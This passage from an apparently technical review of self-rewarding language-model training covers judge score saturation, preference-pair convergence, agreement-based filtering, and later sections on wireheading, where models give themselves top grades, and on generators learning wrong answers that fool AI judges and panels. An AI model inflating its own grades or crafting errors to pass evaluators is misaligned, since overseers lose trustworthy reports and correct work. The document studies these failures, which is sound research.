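| 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% |
| 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% |
| 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% |
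| 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% |

Self-training with length control therefore accounts for about 10 points of the gain and the meta-judge for 4. Average length barely changed, from 1,899 to 2,003 characters, so longer answers do not explain the gain. However, a GPT-4 model did the grading, and the new answers may only have come closer to the style it scores highly. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests that GPT-4 also graded, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

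The evidence that the judge improved is weaker. The judge's agreement with GPT-4 on 170 pairs of answers from the starting model was 55.95% before training and 57.44% after four rounds. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but this didn't last through the later rounds.

### Score saturation

The judge did become more generous. The researchers had each version grade the same set of answers from the starting model, and the average grade rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds.

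The meta-judge caused much of this. In the first round, when two gradings gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time. Training on these choices taught the judge to give higher scores, and it also changed the meta-judge because both roles share weights. By the second round, the meta-judge chose the higher score 98% of the time, so it was rewarding higher scores almost regardless of accuracy.

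Uniform inflation is harmless only until the scores reach the top of the scale. Suppose that an answer of quality $q$ receives the grade

$$s = \min(5,\; q + b),$$

where $b$ is the judge's bias. Two answers of quality 3.5 and 4.5 are a full point apart when $b = 0$. When $b = 1$, they score 4.5 and 5, and the difference has halved. When $b = 1.5$, both score 5, and the loop has no preference pair to learn from.

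Before the difference disappears, it becomes small enough for random errors to reverse it. If each grade has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the loop averages $N$ grades per answer, the chance that the worse answer scores higher is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/N}}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference between their average grades and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 11 grades and $\sigma = 0.5$, this chance is about 1% when the answers are half a point apart and 32% when they are a tenth of a point apart. Grades near the ceiling probably vary less, which would reduce the second figure, but the direction is the same.

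GRPO can hide the problem because it divides by the spread of the scores. Four answers with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 4.9 receive the same advantages as four with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1. The update therefore penalizes a trivial difference, which may be noise, as strongly as a serious failure.

The judge partly made up for the lack of room near the top of the scale by giving grades such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions asked for whole points. The researchers still list score saturation among the method's main limitations. They trained the judge only in the first two of the four rounds, because the meta-judge had also come to favour whichever grading it saw first. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes a later comparison in which meta-judges were about as biased as single judges, apart from a modest improvement in position bias.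 A second layer of judging by the same model is therefore not a dependable way to correct the first.

### When the two answers grow alike

Even with a perfectly accurate judge, the DPO update would shrink as the model improves. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so its worst answers improve too, and the difference between winner and loser gets smaller.

To see why, let $m = \beta[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]$ be the margin inside the DPO loss, where $h_\theta$ again compares the model with its frozen reference copy. The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$. Only the model's own probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient is

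$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big].$$

At the start of a round, the model and the reference are identical, so $m = 0$ and the factor $1-\sigma(m)$ is one half. The size of the update then depends on the bracket. If the two answers are the same, the bracket is zero. If they share their first 50 tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel, and the model learns only from the later tokens.

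Two answers can also say the same thing in different words. For this case, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, derive a bound. If $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the model's internal representations of the two answers, then

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \le C\,\|z_w - z_l\|,$$

where $C$ is a finite number that depends on the pair. As the representations converge, the bound goes to zero, provided $C$ doesn't grow. The proof assumes that each answer corresponds to exactly one representation and that the gradient varies smoothly between representations, which is an idealisation for text made of separate tokens.

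A small gradient also does not necessarily stop training, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale it. The more practical danger is that the useful part of the gradient becomes small compared with the noise, especially when the judge can no longer distinguish the better of the two answers.

Wang and colleagues measured the convergence in Llama 3.1-8B. Over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, the difference in quality between winners and losers, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to about a ninth of its initial size. Their remedy takes the two answers from different generations of the model:

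1. The current model and the original model each write seven answers, and the current model grades them all.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the winner. The loser is the lowest-scoring answer from either model, which usually means one from the weaker original.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers. If the current model grades the best of them above the existing winner, it becomes the new winner.
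5. DPO trains the current model on the updated pairs, and the temporary model is no longer needed.

Each round of this method trains two models, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four of the original. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.1-8B had a win rate of 29.44% with this method and 19.69% with the original. The length-controlled win rates were 27.94% and 19.92%. Most of the benefit came from the old losing answers. Using them without the future model gave a length-controlled win rate of 25.73% after four rounds.

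With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate rose from 3.42% to 8.20%, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 3.37% to 3.41%, so almost all of the gain disappears after accounting for length.

Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o both graded the final answers and wrote the examples that first taught the models to judge. The new method may therefore have scored higher because it taught GPT-4o's preferences more efficiently. It also scored higher on tests with answer keys, but by smaller amounts: 56.3% compared with 55.0% on GSM8K, and 26.2% compared with 23.8% on HumanEval, a difference of about four programs.

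Wang and colleagues also replaced the self-scores with grades from a separate 13-billion-parameter judge. The win rate with their method rose to 35.40%, which they take as a sign that self-judging may lose its advantage against a stronger reward model. But the same model's length-controlled win rate was 19.87%, well below the 27.94% their method reached with self-scores, so at least on this test, using the outside judge mainly led to longer answers.

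### Keeping only scores that agree

Another approach is to look for signs that a self-score is unreliable. A model trained with DPO provides a second way to score an answer $y$, without a judging prompt. This implicit reward, $\beta h_\theta(y)$, is the amount by which training has raised the answer's log-probability, scaled by $\beta$.

When Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B by ordinary self-rewarding, the prompted judge and the implicit reward disagreed on about half of all pairs in every round, which is the rate expected by chance. On a public test of reward models, the prompted judge was right only about 50% of the time, so for this model the loop was training on nearly random labels.

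Their method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards, uses a pair for DPO only if the two judges prefer the same answer. It also adds a consistency loss, which pulls each judge towards the other's verdict when the other is at least 70% confident:

$$L = \mathbf{1}[\text{judges agree}]\; L_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{consistency}}.$$

Selecting by agreement helps if the judges make different mistakes. If they are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$ and their errors are independent, a verdict on which they agree is right with probability

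$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}.$$

If their errors are independent, judges that are 60% and 70% accurate would be right 78% of the time when they agree. If one of them is only guessing, its agreement adds no evidence that the other is right, and if both share a false belief, they will agree on the wrong answer. Training them to agree makes their errors less independent over time.

Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.81% to 24.92%, while ordinary self-rewarding ended at 10.74% and a separate reward model trained on outside preference data reached 15.91%. A GPT-4 model graded the answers, whose average length doubled from 953 to 1,941 characters. Controlling for length should remove much of the effect of longer answers on the win rate, but not the effect of differences in style. Accuracy on GSM8K and on a broad test of knowledge didn't change.

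Zhou and colleagues repeated the last round with one part removed each time to find out which parts mattered. The full method improved from 18.49% to 24.92% in that round. It reached 22.69% without the consistency loss and 22.43% without selection by agreement. Removing the extra judging prompts, the length penalty or the adjusted reference model lowered the result by 1.1 to 1.5 points. No single part accounts for most of the gain, although leaving one out from the beginning could have a larger effect.

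*CREAM* (2024) compares the model with its own past instead. It uses the implicit reward to rank the answers to each request, once with the current model and once with the previous one. The agreement between the two rankings gives a weight $C$ between 0 and 1, and the loss mixes each preference with its reverse:

$$L = C\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w).$$

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = C$. If the two generations agree completely, the loss reduces to ordinary DPO. If they agree no more than chance, $C$ is one half, the loss is lowest at a margin of zero, and the model learns no preference.

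The results for a Llama 3 model come from tests with answer keys, so neither length nor a grader's taste can explain them easily:

| Test | Before self-training | Self-rewarding, prompted judge | Self-rewarding, implicit reward | CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 86.78 | 83.75 | 87.17 | 89.52 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 80.14 | 76.28 | 81.23 | 83.36 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 86.40 | 80.20 | 87.30 | 90.20 |
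| SIQA (social situations) | 69.50 | 66.63 | 70.37 | 72.06 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 78.39 | 78.99 | 77.48 | 81.73 |

After two rounds, the prompted judge made the model worse on four of the five tests. The implicit reward did better, and the consistency weight improved its results by 1.7 to 4.3 points. For small models, grading by prompt may be the less reliable way to get a self-score.

### Scoring during reinforcement learning

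The methods so far grade a large batch of answers and then train on it. Online methods grade answers as the model writes them, so the judge can change with every update. This keeps the judge trained on the generator's current errors, but it also leaves less time to notice a flaw the model has learned before it affects the next scores.

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge accurate by mixing three kinds of task in the same GRPO training. On mathematics and programming problems, an automatic check supplies the reward. On preference data, the model scores several answers whose ranking is known. On open-ended requests, it writes eight answers, scores them all in a single prompt, and receives those scores as rewards. Training adds these requests only after 100 steps, when the model has had some practice at judging.

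The reward for judging is Kendall's $\tau$, which counts the pairs that the model puts in the right order and subtracts those it gets wrong:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} \operatorname{sign}\big[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\big].$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's score for answer $i$, $g_i$ is that answer's correct rank (higher is better), and $N$ is the number of answers. A judge that gives every answer 5 out of 5 earns zero, so the method directly penalises saturation on this part of the data.

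With Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 42.24 for the same training with a separate reward model and 41.61 for the untrained model. GPT-4o graded the answers, and Lu and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so the 2.6-point difference between the two methods could come from length or style. On two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition graded against an answer key, accuracy was 16.46% with URPO and 12.08% with the separate reward model, or about 10 problems out of 60 instead of 7. With Qwen3-8B, the two methods were equally good at mathematics.

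In experiments with different training mixtures, the model needed preference data to judge well. When Lu and colleagues left that data out, the model scored 62.39 on RewardBench, a test of judging, only about 5 points above the untrained model. With preference data and checkable problems, it scored 85.15, more than the separate reward model's 83.55. But that mixture contained no open-ended requests, so the model never trained on its own scores. The result is therefore good evidence that one model can learn both to write and to grade from outside labels, but it provides little evidence about learning from self-scores.

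A judge that does better on a test of judging doesn't necessarily train the writer better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used separate 4-billion-parameter models as writer and judge. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, training it raised the writer's peak rating to 803. By step 460, however, the rating had fallen to 501, while a writer with an untrained judge was at 542. This reversal did not occur with judges that answered without reasoning. A separate comparison of saved versions of the judge found that the most accurate one was not necessarily the best to train against.

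*LaSeR* (2025) computes the self-score with much less compute. It uses the probability that the model gives to one chosen token at the end of an answer, so the model doesn't have to write a verdict. An extra loss trains this score to match the reward from an external verifier. The score can then be used in further training or to choose among answers later, but its standard for a good answer comes from the verifier.

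Large developers have used similar anchors. Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, describes a self-critique reward for tasks that no program can check. The model compares its own answers in pairs, using rubrics that include general values, rules against known forms of reward hacking, and criteria that people wrote for particular requests. Moonshot used preference data to teach the model to judge before reinforcement learning began. During training, it kept updating the critic with results from checkable tasks, to keep the more subjective judgments partly tied to objective ones. Moonshot notes that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous, because they discourage hedging. K2's benchmark results reflect all of its training, so they can't show how much the self-critique contributed. The same is true of DeepSeek-V4,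 which combines writer and judge in one model.

### Training without outside labels

*RLSR* (2025) argues that a model can do without these anchors. In its full loop, the model writes the questions, solves them and judges the solutions. The argument relies on checking being easier than solving, and on judges becoming more reliable as models improve. It holds only where the model can carry out the check, and small models failed to do so even on Sudoku. *RLSR* also leaves open how to prevent reward hacking.

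*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest reported gain without outside labels. It trained Qwen3-8B using only the requests from existing datasets. For each request, the model writes four answers and compares every pair four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins. Each verdict also earns a reward of 1 if it matches the overall ranking and −1 if it contradicts it.

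To control length, the method counts a comparison only if the two answers differ in length by less than about 20%, and it gives a win less weight when the winner is longer. The average summary stayed near 600 tokens with this rule but grew past 1,000 within a few dozen steps without it.

The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 52.37% to 59.90%, while the average answer became slightly shorter, from 3,100 to 3,017 characters, so length is unlikely to explain the gain. Style still could, because GPT models graded every result. Ou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave similar verdicts on summaries, but two models from the same developer may well favor the same styles. In story writing, the new model won 61.5% of comparisons with the old one, but its stories were also 21% longer, and that test does not correct for length.

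Ou and colleagues ran the older methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B, without their human-ranked seed examples. Self-rewarding then ended at 51.29%, slightly below the untrained model, and Meta-Rewarding ended at 54.73%. Much of the earlier success may have come from the seed examples, though Qwen3-8B also started out stronger and had less room to improve.

Removing the reward for consistent verdicts lowered SERL's result from 59.90% to 54.50%, so training the judge evidently helped. But that reward measures only whether a verdict agrees with the model's other verdicts. If the judge prefers a confident tone in 70% of its comparisons, the reward pushes it towards preferring that tone every time, whether or not the confident answers are better. The reported training lasted only 48 steps, which may be too short for such a preference to noticeably harm the results.

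## When the model can raise its own grade

A self-score can rise because the answers change or because the model gives higher grades to the same answers. The self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues directly trained only the model's answering. Meta-Rewarding also trained the grading, and its scores drifted towards the top of the scale. A loop can go further and use the grade the model gives itself as its reward.

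Suppose that a model reads a request $x$, writes an answer $y$ and a grade $g$, and earns $g$ as its reward. If $b$ is its usual reward, a policy-gradient method moves the weights, on average, in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(g-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + (g-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(g \mid x, y)\Big].$$

The term in $y$ makes answers with high grades more likely, while the term in $g$ makes high grades more likely whatever the answer. Suppose the model's usual reward is 0.75, and it grades the same summary 0.6 once and 0.9 another time. Training then makes the 0.9 grade more likely and the 0.6 grade less likely.

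Raising the grade is probably also easier to learn than writing a better answer. A better summary needs different words for every article, but writing "1" as the grade raises the reward on all of them, so updates from different requests reinforce the same behavior.

### Wireheading

Africa and Ting (2026) study this kind of loop in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The word goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food.

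Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, the score works as designed but measures the goal poorly, so a developer can respond by designing a better score. In wireheading, the model can ignore the marking guide and give itself the top score, so the developer has to take away its control over the score rather than improve the guide.

### Why the top grade beats honest work

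The proof starts from a general model of an agent that can't see the full state of the world. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation. The agent's reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the observation, but the developer cares about the true state. An action is honest if it affects the observation only by changing the world, and manipulative if it changes the observation directly, like holding a match under a thermometer instead of heating the room.

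Africa and Ting make three assumptions:

1. One manipulative action earns the maximum reward of 1, whatever the state of the world.
2. No honest action earns more than $r$ on average, where $r$ is less than 1.
3. The manipulative action is available in every state.

A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. An agent that manipulates at every step therefore earns

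$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

and no strategy can do better, because 1 is the highest possible reward at each step. Now suppose the agent takes one honest action and then behaves as well as it can. It earns at most $r$ now and at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ from all later steps. Manipulating now is better by at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r.$$

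When a language model grades itself, an action is a pair $(y, g)$ of an answer and its grade, and the reward is $g$. The model can manipulate the reward by writing any answer and giving it a 1. If honest answers and grades earn at most 0.8, this gains at least 0.2 each time.

The proof relies heavily on its assumptions, especially that a top grade always receives the full reward of 1. Suppose instead that an audit catches a false top grade with probability $c$ and cuts the reward to 0. Cheating then earns $1-c$ on average, which is less than the reward $r$ for honest work when $c$ exceeds $1-r$. If a model's honest work earns 0.95, the audit has to catch just over 5% of false top grades. If its honest work earns 0.2, the audit has to catch more than 80%, so this kind of audit is least effective where the model is weakest.

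The result also requires honest work to earn a grade below 1. On questions that the model always gets right, honest work already earns 1, so cheating gains nothing. The discount factor $\gamma$ drops out of the result because the agent can return to the top grade at the next step, so by acting honestly once it loses only the difference between the top grade and the honest grade at that step.

The lemma doesn't imply that the answers get worse. A perfect answer and nonsense receive the same reward if both are graded 1, so the reward no longer depends on the answer. Once every grade is 1, no grade is above average and the training signal disappears. The lemma also describes the best possible strategy, which an actual training run may not find.

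### The Control, Honest and Selfgrade experiment

To test whether training finds this strategy, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

- **Control:** the model only answers, and an external score of the answer is the reward.
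- **Honest:** the model answers and then grades itself, but the external score is still the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model answers and grades itself under the same prompts, and its own grade is the reward.

Each run lasted 500 rounds and went through the same 100 examples five times. It trained a small LoRA adapter with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, comparing each reward with a running average of earlier ones. In Honest and Selfgrade, the update combined the log-probabilities of the answer and the grade, so training could affect both.

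In Selfgrade, Llama's average reward on summaries quickly rose to about 0.95, while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in Control. Grade inflation on summaries reached about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest.

More than half of the inflation therefore appeared even when the grade carried no reward, and the other 0.37 came from using the grade as the reward. That 0.37 may not all come from more generous grading. If the Honest model's summaries were about as good as those in Control, roughly 0.15 of it came from worse summaries and the rest from higher grades.

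On film reviews, inflation in Selfgrade was much lower, at about 0.20. In Honest, it was near zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic, so the models graded themselves about right or slightly too low on tasks with a clear answer.

Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage cheating because the model expects less reward from honest work. A simpler explanation is that the gap in inflation between the tasks may reflect how hard they were for the model, not how strongly it cheated. A model that always gives itself a 1 has inflation of exactly one minus its accuracy, so its inflation is 0.20 if it labels 80% of film reviews correctly and 0.95 if it scores 0.05 on summaries.

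Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right in Selfgrade while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may treat doing the task and inflating the grade as two sources of reward that add up. But in Selfgrade a right answer earned nothing unless it led to a higher grade. Mistral may instead have kept a skill it already had, since single-digit arithmetic is easy for a model of its size and the reward created little pressure to unlearn it.

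The summarisation figures also depend on ROUGE, which served as the true score. ROUGE measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. A model that grades a decent summary 0.75 might be grading reasonably on an ordinary scale and still show inflation of 0.55 if the summary's ROUGE score is 0.20. The comparison between Honest and Selfgrade is more reliable because both conditions use the same measure. A fall from 0.20 to 0.05 probably also reflects a real loss of quality, since a reasonable summary of the article is unlikely to share so few words with the reference.

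Both models are small by current standards, and writing a high number is about the simplest way to manipulate a grade. Africa and Ting note that larger models might resist it or exploit it more subtly. Selfgrade lets training change both the answers and the grades, and they report no test on a fixed set of old answers that would separate the two effects.

### A reward with no criteria

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) gave a model even more freedom over what to reward. After each answer, Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, had to choose the answer's reward, from 0 to 9, with no criteria. The rating had a separate reward that depended only on whether the model named a valid number, so a rating of 9 received the same reward as a rating of 2.

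Zhong ran the training 60 times, using two wordings. In 30 runs, Zhong asked the model what reward it would give its response. In the other 30, Zhong told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. Each run had 600 steps of GRPO on 2,400 prompts, with 16 answers to each prompt. Most prompts were about the model itself, such as its views on AI risk or its welfare, and others were moral dilemmas.

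All the runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced models that behaved very differently. Some claimed human-like feelings, some wrote about bliss or love for the universe, one became a Party loyalist, and another produced hyphenated word salad. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, the models claimed identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

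In one run, the model learned to praise its own answers, calling them complete, well structured and worth "a full Band 10/10". The model reads its answer before rating it, so praise inside the answer can raise the rating even if training never rewards the model for giving high ratings.

GRPO probably contributed to the differences between runs, because dividing by the spread of the rewards magnifies small differences within a group. If fifteen answers get a 9 and one gets an 8, the advantage is about +0.26 for each 9 and −3.87 for the 8. A single lower rating, which may be an accident, pushes the model strongly away from whatever that answer contained. The updated model then writes and rates the next answers, so an early accident can grow into a lasting preference.

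The reward for valid numbers may have favoured high ratings too. Before training, when Zhong asked the model to grade its own answers, it named a single number in only 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those were 9s. In the simplest case, the model chooses a reply from a fixed list and has one adjustable weight per reply. Let $p_k$ be the probability that it names the number $k$, and $V$ the probability that it names any valid number. A policy-gradient step then raises the weight of $k$ by an amount proportional to

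$$p_k\,(1-V).$$

The most common valid reply gets the largest increase, so a reward that is the same for every number can still make 9 more dominant, until almost every reply is valid and $1-V$ is close to zero. A real model is more complicated, but a developer who rewards only the format of a grade shouldn't assume that the grade itself will stay the same.

Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. The claims about inner life need particular caution. The untrained model always denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering. Many trained versions said they had feelings or were conscious, but many also answered yes to almost any question, so Zhong reported a second set of results that excludes the models that said yes too often. Zhong thinks a model of this size probably has no moral status, but adds that such questions are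 poorly understood.

The experiment can't measure grade inflation, because nothing defines what the right rating would have been. It does show that when nothing ties the rating to a task, a loop can go off course even if the reward for rating doesn't depend on how high the rating is.

### Which tokens the training changes

A developer can find the most direct form of wireheading by checking what the model earns for each part of its output. In the experiments above, and in a system for writing research reports, the rewards were:

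| Loop | Reward for the answer | Reward for the grade or rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Selfgrade | The model's own grade | The model's own grade |
| Honest | External score of the answer | External score of the answer |
| Zhong | The model's own rating | Naming a valid number |
| Research reports | Score under the chosen rubric | Consistency across reports |

In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026), one set of weights writes research reports and selects the rubric for scoring them. The evaluator's reward depends on how well several reports on the same query agree, so a generous score doesn't directly raise it. This prevents the simplest form of wireheading, although a rubric so easy that every report meets it might also produce good agreement.

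A model that writes its own grading criteria can raise its grade by lowering the standard. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), a model writes a rubric and then an answer, and part of its reward depends on how well the answer meets that rubric. The paper warns that the model could write a few trivial criteria, so it adds a score against a reference rubric and favours lists of about ten criteria, with the benefit falling to zero at five and fifteen. The length preference discourages very short lists, but the model could still write ten easy criteria, so the reference rubric has to provide most of the protection.

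Developers can also leave the grade's tokens out of the update. Training then no longer directly rewards writing a high grade, but training on the answers can still shift the grades because both roles share weights. Leaving out these tokens also doesn't correct a model that was already overconfident.

The Honest condition has the same limitation. Training did include the grade's tokens, but the reward was the external score $q$ of the answer, which doesn't depend on the grade. For a given answer, the average update from the grade's tokens is

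$$(q-b)\;\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(g \mid x,y)\big] = 0,$$

because the probabilities of all possible grades always add up to 1. On average, nothing pushed the grades up, and nothing pushed them towards the truth either. Despite its name, the condition didn't reward honesty, so it isn't surprising that inflation of 0.55 remained on summaries.

Correcting the grades requires a reward that depends on their accuracy. One option is to give each grade $g$ a reward of $1-(g-q)^2$, where $q$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 70% chance of being right then gets the highest average reward by grading its answer 0.7. This requires a trustworthy value of $q$ for at least some answers, which the model can't supply by grading itself.

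Africa and Ting also warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades even when they earn no reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it. Their experiment can't test this, and the related evidence is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for whether reinforcement learning makes a model care more about pleasing its grader than about the intended task. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the test to the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported.

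Even a grade that training can't change directly may reward the wrong answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model that trained on its own evaluations for long enough learned to write incorrect solutions that its evaluator accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell sharply.

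## When wrong answers become more convincing

A loop can go wrong even if the judge's standards never change, because the generator can learn to write more of the wrong answers the judge accepts. Zhou audited how many wrong answers Qwen3 models accept, and also trained the models on those verdicts to see whether this would happen.

### Training on accepted answers

Each round of training had four steps:

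1. The model answered 128 questions from the GSM8K training set, four times each, in the format that suppresses its reasoning.
2. The same model scored every answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct one, and accepted those that scored at least 0.5.
3. An accepted and a rejected answer to the same question formed a preference pair.
4. DPO trained a LoRA adapter on the pairs, for at most 96 steps.

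Zhou ran two rounds with each of three random seeds and audited the results on 1,319 test questions. The judge's pass rate for Qwen3-4B's answers rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while their accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90%, and accuracy on a sample of 128 questions showed no clear change.

Zhou had the untrained judge grade the wrong answers from before and after training, to rule out a more lenient judge as the cause. The share it accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The number of wrong answers barely changed, so the generator had learned to make its errors more convincing.

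Zhou also ran a control that kept the same questions and DPO training but used the answer key to choose the winning answers. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the judge–truth gap moved by less than 1 point. In an otherwise matching run where the judge chose the winners, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. DPO alone did not produce the inflation, so it came from the judge's verdicts.

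Giving the judge its own weights doesn't prevent the problem. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with GRPO, using separate judges with frozen weights. Across 12 pairings of generator and judge, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose more than 4 points above its starting level, yet the judges accepted more answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, acceptance of the smaller generator's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The models wrote out their solutions, so the effect doesn't require suppressed reasoning.

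When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger generator gained 5.4 points. The smaller one showed no clear gain under either reward, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges.

For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a wrong solution to a problem in which Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Every line looks like part of a correct solution, and a reader would notice the mistake only by redoing the last addition.

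Within each model family, larger judges kept more of their initial ability to reject wrong answers during training. With the smaller generator, Wang found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge lost 98% of this ability, the 3-billion one lost 82% and the 7-billion one lost 37%. But judges of about 7 or 8 billion parameters from other families lost much more, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo 2. How well a judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training predicted this decline better than its size did.

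### How general the effect is

When the Qwen3 models reasoned in full, Zhou found much smaller gaps between the judge's scores and true accuracy. The models were 76–88% accurate before training, and the gap after training was 9–13 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model was truthful 89% of the time, and the judge slightly understated its accuracy.

In one run with full reasoning, the gap was small only because the trained model rarely gave wrong answers. Its judge still accepted 54% of them.

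Chance also affects the outcome. Zhou repeated the loop five times with Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge. In three runs, the pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% while accuracy stayed around 24%. In the other two, the pass rate didn't rise. All five runs started from the same model, so a single run without this problem is weak evidence that a set-up is safe.

### Other models accept the same errors

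If Qwen3-4B had only learned to exploit its own quirks as a judge, other models should have rejected the new errors. Zhou had several of them grade its answers from before and after training. Discrimination is again the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Discrimination, before | Discrimination, after |
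|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.313 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.360 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.377 | 0.165 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.207 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.270 | 0.082 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.311 | 0.086 |

All the other models accepted more wrong answers after the training, even though they had no part in it. The increase was smallest for Llama. Wang also found that transfer to Llama was only partial. A 3-billion-parameter Llama judge rejected most of the errors that the smallest Qwen judge had missed, but accepted some that the larger Qwen judges had missed.

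The panel accepted an answer only if all three judges did. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the run shown here, barely stricter than Llama alone, and 65% on average over three runs. If the judges had made mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted about 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% after.

Adding more judges helps less than one would expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports this for a panel from seven model families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that the nine verdicts together held about as much information as two independent votes, and that going beyond five judges added almost nothing. A standard formula shows why. If every pair of votes has correlation $\rho$, then $n$ votes are worth

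$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.39, nine votes are worth 2.2, and no number of extra judges can bring the total above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. The correlations between Zhou's three judges were 0.29 to 0.38, which makes the panel worth about 1.8 votes.

Zhou then made the panel's unanimous approval the training reward. The panel went from accepting 41% of wrong answers to accepting 73%, and its discrimination fell from 0.357 to 0.061, while accuracy didn't change. A Qwen3-14B judge that had no part in the reward also accepted more wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%. To pass three judges at once, the generator apparently had to write errors that would get past almost any similar judge. Training on Llama's verdicts alone also failed, leaving a gap of 40 points.

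### Why combining verdicts doesn't remove shared errors

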